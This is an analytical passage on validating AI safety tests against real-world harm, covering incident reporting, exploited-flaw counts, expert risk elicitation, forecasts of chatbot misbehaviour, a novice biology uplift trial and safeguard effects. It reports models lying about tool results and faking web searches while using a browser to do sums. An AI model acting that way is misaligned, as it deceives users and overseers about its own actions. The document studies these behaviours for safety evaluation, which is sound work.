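New laws should produce better records of the most serious events. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, from when the developer learns that its model was involved. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety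 incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

Both sets of reports go to regulators, not the public. California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and the law requires it to be anonymised and aggregated. Regulators may be able to compare incidents with the test results of particular models, but outsiders won't. The reporting deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or its model's role in it, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice the harm.

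### Misuse that developers catch

Developers can see how people use their own models, which makes it much easier to link misuse to a model. According to The Next Web, Google's threat researchers watched a group linked to China tell the Gemini model to act as a security expert while the group looked for flaws in router software. Google knows which model the group used and how many other people use that model, but it may never learn whether the group attacked anyone with what it found.

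Counts of detected misuse also depend on how hard a company looks for it. If the company doubles its team of investigators and bans twice as many accounts, misuse may not have changed. The counts are comparable between releases only if the company searches the same way each time, or measures how much misuse each method misses.

When attackers use a model that investigators don't run, the investigators have to infer AI use from the attack itself. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker Google had found using a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that has no fix yet. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the evidence included an invented severity score and textbook formatting in the code. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google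 doesn't believe the attackers used Gemini, so the model remains unidentified.

Google may have stopped this attack before it began, and the attackers' errors probably hindered it too. An analyst could count the case as an attempt, but not as a known harm, and couldn't attribute it to any model release. Attackers can also learn to remove such traces from their code.

### A hundred thousand software flaws

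Cybersecurity has unusually good records. When researchers report a software flaw, an authorised organisation gives it a public identifier, called a CVE. Other organisations keep catalogues of the flaws that attackers have exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI, and says that the share exploited has stayed at about 1.4%.

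If the share of flaws that are exploited stays constant while the total number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. The 1.4% exploited so far in 2026 amounts to 1,363 flaws. Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* gives 884 for all of 2025, so the number has already risen by 54% with almost seven weeks of 2026 left.

The 1.4% is also not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the exploited flaws it counts are older. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in a period by the number published in that period. For 2025, this method gives 884 out of 48,150, or 1.8%. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited only 422 of the flaws published that year, or about 0.9%. Only the 0.9% comes from tracking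 one group of flaws over time. By VulnCheck's method, the share has fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

The number of published flaws is also a poor denominator because, as APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out, it can grow just because organisations clear backlogs or publish more of their security advisories. The website Zero Day Clock never divides exploited flaws by published ones, largely because more organisations can now issue identifiers.

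The measured growth in exploitation depends on who is counting and over what period. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from the security researchers Cisco Talos, who used the US government's catalogue. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's count.

| Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
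|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | +45% | +10% |
| Talos, 2026 against a year earlier | +105% | +37% |
| VulnCheck, 2026 to mid-November against all of 2025 | +108% | +54% |
| Google, monthly average for January to August 2026 against 2025 | – | +71% |

VulnCheck's figures are hard to reconcile with a steady trend. It listed 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month. To reach 1,363 by mid-November, it must have listed more than 190 a month from July. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, showed only 674 by the end of August, so most of the increase would have come after that. Attackers may have become much more active, but VulnCheck may also have added a batch of older flaws or changed how it counts.

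None of these figures measures harm directly. A flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one computer or a million, and the totals don't record victims, losses or whether the attackers used AI. Finding a flaw can also prevent harm if the software's owner fixes it in time. Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited only one of the flaws.

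Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. By then, attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. These records can't show whether attackers do more damage when they have AI, or which model release, if any, contributed to the rise in exploitation.

### Why the newest releases look safest

Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so Garrity warns that the figures for recent flaws will keep growing. Counts of harm from AI models have the same problem, because the newest models have had the least time to cause harm and investigators have had the least time to find it. These counts are censored, as in the myeloma trials where follow-up ended before some patients had relapsed.

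Suppose a model causes harm at a steady rate, and each case becomes known after a random delay that follows an exponential distribution with a median of 80 days. This was VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited in the first half of 2026. After T days, the share of the harm so far that has become known is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT), where λ = ln 2 / 80.

Anthropic announced the successor to Mythos 5.1 after 69 days. At that point (T = 69), only 25% of the harm done so far would be known.

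Censoring can create a false association between a test and harm. In an invented example, a company replaces its model every three months. Each model causes 100 incidents, spread evenly over those three months, and the median reporting delay is six months.

| Invented release | Months since launch | True incidents | Incidents reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 100 | 70 |
| B | 9 | 100 | 58 |
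| C | 6 | 100 | 40 |
| D | 3 | 100 | 15 |

The models are equally harmful, but the newest looks almost five times as safe as the oldest. If scores on a refusal test had risen by the same amount with each release, the R² between score and reported harm would be 0.98. The company might conclude that its safety training was working and that the test was an excellent surrogate.

Comparing all releases at the same age avoids this. VulnCheck, for example, counts flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. It found roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, which Garrity considers in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. But a short window misses harms that appear later, and waiting long enough to catch them delays the answer until the model is obsolete.

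Analysts can also divide each count by the share of harms they expect to have been reported so far. For release D, this gives the correct total of about 100, but chance variation in the 15 reports gives that estimate a standard error of about 25. The correction also fails if delays change. VulnCheck's median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of this fall could be an illusion, because when the number of new flaws surges, the catalogue gains many that are too young to have had a long delay.

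Harm counts can also change after publication. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its count of 2025 zero-day attacks may change as researchers discover past incidents. Researchers running a validation study would therefore need to record when they collected their harm figures and repeat the analysis later.

### Catastrophes leave only zeros

Waiting longer doesn't help us measure the worst harms, because we hope they never happen. If each release had a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent releases would be (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is about 14%. Twenty releases without a catastrophe therefore rule out only risks above about 14% per release, with 95% confidence. To rule out risks above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, we would need about 3,000 such releases.

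A record of zeros gives some information about overall risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common they can be. But the record can't be used to judge whether a test works, because a test that rated every model as dangerous would fit the zeros as well as one that rated every model as safe. Analysts can't calculate a trial-level R² if every release has the same outcome, just as they can't if the test gives every release the same verdict.

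A single catastrophe wouldn't be enough to validate a test either, because the fitted line would depend almost entirely on that one release. To validate a test for catastrophic risk, researchers have to use a milder or earlier outcome.

### Outcomes between the test and the harm

Several things have to happen before a dangerous skill does any damage. For hacking, the chain looks like this:

1. Capability: the model solves hacking exercises in a test.
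2. Uplift: people with the model break into practice systems more often than people without it.
3. Attempted misuse: criminals use the model to attack real companies.
4. Incident: an attack succeeds.
5. Harm: the victims lose money or data, or a hospital has to turn patients away.

Each step could serve as a surrogate for the later ones, but the association weakens at every link. If the relationships are linear and the scatter at each link is unrelated to the earlier steps, the R² for the whole chain is the product of the R² values of its links. If each of the four links had an R² of 0.8, the test would predict attempted misuse, two links away, with an R² of 0.64, and harm, four links away, with an R² of about 0.41.

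Uplift is the easiest of these outcomes to link to a model, because researchers decide who can use it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third group in which the model works alone, to check whether the people contribute anything. They also recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. But even a large trial, such as the one with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, can't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

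Attempted misuse is probably the most practical outcome for routine validation. It is common enough to count, appears fairly early and involves real criminals. Companies could publish the number of confirmed attempts per million users for each model and describe how they searched for them. They would also need to report safeguards separately, because a new filter can reduce successful misuse without changing what the model can do. OpenAI's counts of misbehaviour in real use are easier to collect, but many of them involve no one who intends harm.

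Confirmed incidents are a closer measure of harm, so they would be better to count where investigators can identify which model was used. Fraud and account theft happen often enough to study, but biological attacks do not. A hacking test that predicts account theft might also provide some evidence about larger cyberattacks, since some of the skills are the same. It would provide very little evidence about biological weapons, which depend on laboratory work and materials.

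### Letting experts estimate the link

When nobody can count an outcome, experts can estimate how it varies with a model's test score. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* for one step of a cyberattack on a large company, in which criminals who have already got in create and deploy malware. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

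The researchers chose five puzzles, with solving times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked security experts to suppose it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model. The experts had been told the chance without a model was 25%, a figure that came from forecasters. The experts made a first estimate alone, discussed it for five minutes and then revised it.

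The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all the puzzles. If nothing else changed, expected damage would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with the models of the time and 1.6 to 2.6 with the more capable model.

The wide range for the stronger model came largely from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For the fourth puzzle, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other. The first group thought a model with such skills would greatly help criminals, many of whom have limited technical ability. The second thought real malware development is much messier than isolated puzzles, and few criminals know how to use a model well. The groups disagreed about whether the test is a valid surrogate, so more precise puzzle scores wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

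The pilot was also small. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the task. Some participants said seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had raised their estimates.

The later methodology by Murray, Barrett and colleagues extends this to whole attacks. Researchers choose a scenario, break it into steps and estimate the risk without AI from past cases. They then choose benchmarks that match the steps, ask experts how each level of performance would change the estimates, and combine the answers. The basic calculation is

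expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to show how uncertain the total is. If a model raised the chance of success from 25% to 50% and doubled the number of attempts, expected damage would quadruple. The calculation doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. The method also probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage.

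*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the leading AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. But human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine. For the other eight, the researchers had language models play security experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the language models predicted less total risk than the humans and were more confident. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

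These models are useful for finding where experts disagree and which step most needs a trial. They can't supply the true outcome for a validation study, because they calculate harm from the test score. Comparing the calculated harm with the test score would give a high R² even if every expert were wrong about the real world.

Researchers can still check the predictions against harm that other people have counted. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. Consistent yearly figures showing no effect would be strong evidence against the model. For cybercrime, such a check may be possible within a few years. A predicted tenfold rise in the yearly risk of a biological weapons attack, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, would be harder to check because the most likely observation at either level of risk is another year with no attack.

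## Do test results predict later outcomes in the data that exist?

Several research groups have compared early results with outcomes counted later. The four comparisons below come closest to what a validation needs, but none measures real-world harm. Only the headline experiments include enough independent comparisons to estimate a trial-level R² with any precision.

| Setting | Early result | Later outcome | Independent comparisons |
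|---|---|---|---|
| Successive OpenAI chatbots | Misbehaviour in simulated conversations | Misbehaviour in real conversations | 3 changes of model |
| Novices in a biology laboratory | Models' scores on written tests | Success at laboratory tasks | 1 trial |
| Headlines on a media website | Ratings by an AI judge | Readers' clicks | 183 pairs of headlines |
| AI models doing office work | Score on a benchmark index | Graded work tasks | A few models, no control |

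### Forecasting how often a chatbot misbehaves

At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had new models answer real messages that users had sent to earlier ones. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a software tool had returned. An AI grader labelled each reply yes or no for each kind, so the forecasts and the outcomes are both rates calculated from these labels.

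The researchers compared the simulation with a more traditional test from OpenAI's system cards, which uses adversarial prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so across three changes of model, each method made 27 predictions about whether a rate would rise or fall. The simulation was right 20 times and the adversarial prompts 16 times. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the adversarial prompts seven times (54%).

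The adversarial prompts were wrong in six of those 13 cases, and three of the six were about extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change in all three cases, while the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 2.5. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the adversarial prompts seven times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

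Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting its direction. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
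| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error for GPT-5.4. The simulation also predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model, but it did not (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, so common kinds of misbehaviour affected the score most. The simulation's success on lying about tools and its failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at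 least 1.5. This result is more useful for safety because a no-change forecast can never predict a rise.

The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the adversarial prompts did (p = 0.047), but this result is less firm than one from a registered test would normally be. The team improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected an error in the estimates based on adversarial prompts, which made those estimates more accurate. They say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

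Most of the largest errors seem fixable. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation, the rates still differed from those in real use, so the main problem was the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, not the use of old conversations. They estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the software that generated the simulated replies, which they have since changed, differed from the software that serves real users.

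### Sixty pairs are not sixty trials

The correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates is high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have done about as well as the simulation. In the published data, GPT-5.2's rates have a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-5.4's actual rates, compared with 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts.

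A trial-level R² compares changes instead. The published rates allow a rough version for the nine kinds of disallowed content, using the logarithm of each change in the simulated and real rates. Over the 27 changes, R² for the simulation is about 0.36, or 0.29 without extremism, where the rates are based on very few cases. The adversarial prompts have usable rates for 23 of the changes, and on those R² is about 0.35 for the adversarial prompts and 0.29 for the simulation. The difference is far too small to mean anything, but it gives no sign that the simulation better predicts how much a rate will change.

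These 27 changes come from only three model updates (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4). Each new model is trained differently from the last, which can shift many kinds of misbehaviour together. The real-world rates of hate, harassment, extremism and sexual content involving minors all rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. Those four categories supply nine of the 13 large changes in the comparison of directions, so an analyst who counts them separately counts much the same event several times.

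If the 27 changes were independent, the 95% interval for an R² of 0.36 would run from 0.08 to 0.64. If only the three changes of model count as independent observations, Fisher's formula divides by √(3 − 3), which is zero, and the interval covers every possible value. Finding out whether the simulation will work for the next model requires data from more releases, because adding categories would only show whether it works for other kinds of misbehaviour.

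### Why misbehaviour is not yet harm

To connect these rates with harm, OpenAI would need to know what users did next, which a label on a single reply can't show.

The same AI grader labelled the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison consistent, but the forecast will look accurate even if the grader always misses a subtle kind of deception, both before and after release. For several kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning.

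The data exclude some settings where serious misuse might happen. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models. They also had data only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and someone planning a crime might well not be among them.

Very rare failures are hard to detect with any method based on ordinary conversations. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including even one case. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for this, but they still recommend separate tests for the worst outcomes.

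The effect of a release is also hard to isolate in these data. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this weekly variation came from changes OpenAI made while the model was in use, such as new standing instructions.

Outside researchers can run a less accurate version of this simulation with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy is modest, but outside researchers could apply the method to models from several companies and so gather data on more releases than any one developer has.

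### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by testing whether people with AI could do laboratory work that they could not do without it. Written tests had suggested that they might. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to an account one of the trial's organisers wrote for METR.

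The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a stand-in virus, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

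| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| A typical task, from a model that pools all five tasks | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The pooled figure includes two other tasks, measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished. The result suggests a modest benefit but doesn't rule out a small harm.

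Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. For the AI group, that meant about 21 of 77 people, but only four succeeded. The tasks were much harder for novices than the experts had thought. However, the trial did not rule out that AI doubles a novice's chance of success, because the predicted ratio of 2.25 (27% to 12%) lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

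### What a pass or fail missed in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more participants finished the step in the AI group. Using a statistical model of how far participants got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. Participants with AI completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. These graded measures fairly consistently suggest a benefit from AI that the main pass/fail outcome doesn't show.

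The one exception among the 22 steps was the last step of the DNA assembly task, where the AI group fell behind after leading at every earlier step. So few people finished that this could easily be chance, but it shows how a surrogate can fail. Someone who had counted only the early steps would have predicted more successes in the AI group.

Hong and colleagues also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the trial had ended, but before they knew who was in which group. They had good reason to, because the supplies they had given participants made the original mark unrealistic. But anyone who wants to check the effect of the change needs the measured amounts of virus.

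### One point on the graph

For completing the core tasks, the log odds ratio is −0.25, with a standard error of 0.69, more than twice the standard error in the eye trial. This gives the vertical position of one imprecise point on the graph of treatment effects, and validating a written test would take many such points.

It is also unclear which test score to assign to the trial. Participants could switch between models from three companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 became available to them during the trial. The trial shows that models can score high on a virology test yet give novices little measured benefit, which is a strong reason not to treat the score as a measurement of uplift. It can't show that the score is useless, because a model with a lower score might have helped even less.

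Hong and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify a problem. However, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

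A third reason may be that the models often gave bad advice, according to a later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The study re-examined the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right fragments on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several fragments, only some of them right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the wrong assembly method.

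That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. People who chose the right fragments may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% could overstate how well the others would have done. Still, much of the failure seems to have happened at the computer, where a better model could help. A yes-or-no measure of an early step hid this by passing people who had not really completed the step.

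Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. If so, the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models, and the relationship between test scores and uplift may also have changed. A model that picks the wrong DNA fragment might be no use, even if it answers a virology test perfectly. If a slightly higher-scoring model picks the right fragment, it might help a great deal, and a linear fit between scores and uplift would miss that increase.

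Other human studies don't yet fill the gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices only on written questions and computer tasks. Anthropic's study of the much newer Mythos 5.2 relied mostly on judgments rather than a comparison group.

### Two trials a year

The organiser writing for METR proposes running such trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, to check the written tests that companies run on every model. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the biology trial was running. A trial can't fit into that schedule, but it could show whether the faster tests can be trusted, which is effectively what the surrogate method does.

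The need has grown because models now beat experts on most of these tests. When models did worse than experts, companies could cite that as a reason to think the risk was low. That comparison no longer helps, because nearly every leading model gets the same result.

A trial does not necessarily cost more than a set of test questions. This one cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Staffing is a bigger obstacle than cost, because preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year. The organiser thinks later trials could be quicker, and that adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are there.

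Two trials a year with one model each would take ten years to provide 20 comparisons. With three models in each trial, it would take less than four years. But the three models would share a control group, so a control group that did badly by chance would make all three look more helpful. Each trial would also need to be larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

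So the proposal is unlikely to deliver a precise trial-level R² soon, but it could catch large failures early. Companies would learn within months if a new model scored much higher on the written tests but uplift did not change, or if uplift rose sharply but the scores did not.

The organiser says the plan makes sense only if the risk is tolerable while everyone waits for the next trial and the company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the weights. The 2025 trial covered just one danger, a novice working alone. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

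He also warns that nobody knows whether trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. Participants have a few weeks to learn to use a model, while real users have months, and other companies may build tools that make the model more useful. But Hong and colleagues point out that their participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials.

### Headlines that nobody clicked

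Only one of these data sets has close to as many comparisons as the medical literature, and it is not about safety. It comes from the media website Upworthy, which tested different headlines for the same article by showing them to readers at random and counting clicks. Schultzberg treated each test as a trial in which changing the headline is the treatment, an AI judge's rating of the headline is the surrogate, and the click rate is the true outcome.

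He began with 4,873 experiments from the public archive. He removed those from a period when the randomisation failed and those with too few views, then kept one pair of headlines from each remaining test so that the comparisons would be independent. That left 183 pairs. A small OpenAI model rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it described what readers would get.

Reliability was 0.93 for the changes in rating and 0.74 for the changes in clicks, so noise should have reduced R² by only about a third. After correction for that noise, R² was 0.023, with a 95% interval from zero to about 0.10 (from Fisher's formula, with the same correction). The 183 comparisons are enough to exclude even a moderately useful surrogate, at least for headline changes as a whole. Schultzberg also looked at particular kinds of headline change, with 9 to 27 comparisons each, and found no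 clear link in any of them.

He also calculated how much a new headline's rating would have to improve before an editor could use it without an experiment, accepting a 10% risk that the headline would not increase clicks. The required improvement was 134 points, but the scale allows a change of at most 100, so every headline would still need an experiment.

The judge rated clarity well, but a clear headline can still give nobody a reason to click. Schultzberg chose this mismatch deliberately, so the result doesn't show that AI judges are bad at predicting clicks, and a judge asked to predict them might do much better. The result does show that precise measurement doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A safety test could have the same fault if, for example, it measured how politely a model declines requests while harm depended on what the model does when someone rephrases them.

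### Equal on an index, unequal at work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. It has also given models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, which people grade by the standard they would apply to a colleague's work. Comparing these grades with benchmark scores can show whether the scores predict performance outside the benchmarks, although the outcome measured is useful work rather than harm.

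In October, the index and the work tasks disagreed slightly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was joint first on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but the two models tied at 65% on the work tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The disagreement was much larger in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the two companies' next models roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

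This comparison has no control, and one pair of models isn't enough to calculate a correlation. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a few that happened to suit one model could produce much of a gap like this. The result is also compatible with a high correlation across a wide range of models, because an index can distinguish weak models from strong ones but fail to distinguish between two leading models. Companies need that second distinction when deciding whether to replace one leading model with the next.

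Epoch AI's pass/fail result is the same for all six models in the November round, including the two that are 17 points apart, because none of them met the standard for an employee.

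## How does acting on a test result change its link to harm?

Companies run safety tests so that they can act on the results. They may add safeguards, withhold a model or retrain it, and any of these can change how much harm follows. Analysts who ignore these actions can mistake a good test for a useless one, or the reverse.

### Safeguards can hide a good test

Doctors have the same problem with statistical models that predict illness. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see the warning give fluids and a steroid, and if the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop that low. Anyone who later compares the warnings with the outcomes will find fewer cases of low blood pressure than the model predicted, and may wrongly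 conclude that it exaggerates the risk.

The same thing can happen when an AI model crosses a danger threshold and its developer adds safeguards. In this invented example, the score is the percentage of hacking tasks a model completes. Without safeguards, each percentage point would add 1.5 harm reports per million users, so the test would predict harm perfectly. But any model that scores above 50% gets extra safeguards, which prevent two thirds of the harm.

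| Invented release | Score | Harm without safeguards | Extra safeguards? | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | No | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | No | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 120 | Yes | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 90 | Yes | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | No | 30 |

Comparing each release with the one before gives four changes. The score changes by 20, 40, −20 and −40 points, while observed harm changes by 30, −20, −10 and 0 reports. Both sets of changes average zero, so the covariance depends only on the sum of their products:

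600 − 800 + 200 + 0 = 0.

The trial-level R² is therefore zero, although it would have been 1 without the safeguards. The pass/fail verdict is even more misleading, because the two models that crossed the threshold averaged 35 reports, fewer than the average of 40 for the three that stayed below it. If the safeguards had prevented 90% of the harm, the R² for the score would be 0.30, but the line would slope down, so models with more dangerous skills would appear safer.

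A company's response can also make a test look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* notes that when a treatment is scarce or burdensome, doctors may reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome. The other patients may do badly partly because they went untreated, which makes the prediction look right. Similarly, a company might search harder for misuse of models that crossed a threshold. It would then find more misuse of those models even if all its models were equally harmful.

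Successful prevention can also make a test's warnings less reliable over time. *On the formalism of the screening paradox* (Balayla, 2021) shows that if doctors screen for a disease and treat the cases they find, the disease becomes rarer and a positive result becomes less likely to be correct. Suppose an AI test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, half of the flagged models are dangerous. If developers get better at removing dangerous skills before the test, and only one model in 100 is still dangerous, only about 8% of the flagged models are dangerous. The test's error rates haven't changed, but a developer who sees mostly false alarms may be tempted to drop it.

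### What to record about safeguards

To tell whether a test is weak or safeguards worked, analysts need to estimate how much harm a model would have caused without the safeguards. They would still need this estimate if safeguards were assigned to models at random. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that if some patients receive an effective treatment, a model that predicts untreated risk will seem to overestimate risk, however doctors chose whom to treat.

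Test scores and harm figures often describe different versions of a model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports on a government evaluation of hacking skills that included several closed American models. The evaluators switched off those models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Switching them off is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the public version may do much less harm than the score suggests.

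Companies should therefore record when they introduced each safeguard, which users it covered, and what share of harm it prevented. If that share is b, then

harm without safeguards = observed harm / (1 − b).

For release 3, this gives 40 / (1/3), or 120 reports. The result is very sensitive to b when safeguards are strong. If the safeguards prevented 80% of the harm instead of two-thirds, the correct figure would be 200.

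A count of blocked requests isn't enough to estimate b. Many blocked requests come from students or security staff, and an attacker may rephrase a blocked request or switch to another model. Companies can hire testers to attack the protected model, but criminals may be more persistent. Counting attempted misuse, whether or not it succeeds, avoids part of the problem, although strong safeguards may discourage people from trying.

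For mild harms such as spam, a company could randomly assign users to a stricter or looser filter and compare the results. Comparing Claude Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.2, its more heavily safeguarded version, would be less reliable because the two have different users.

### Withheld models leave no harm data

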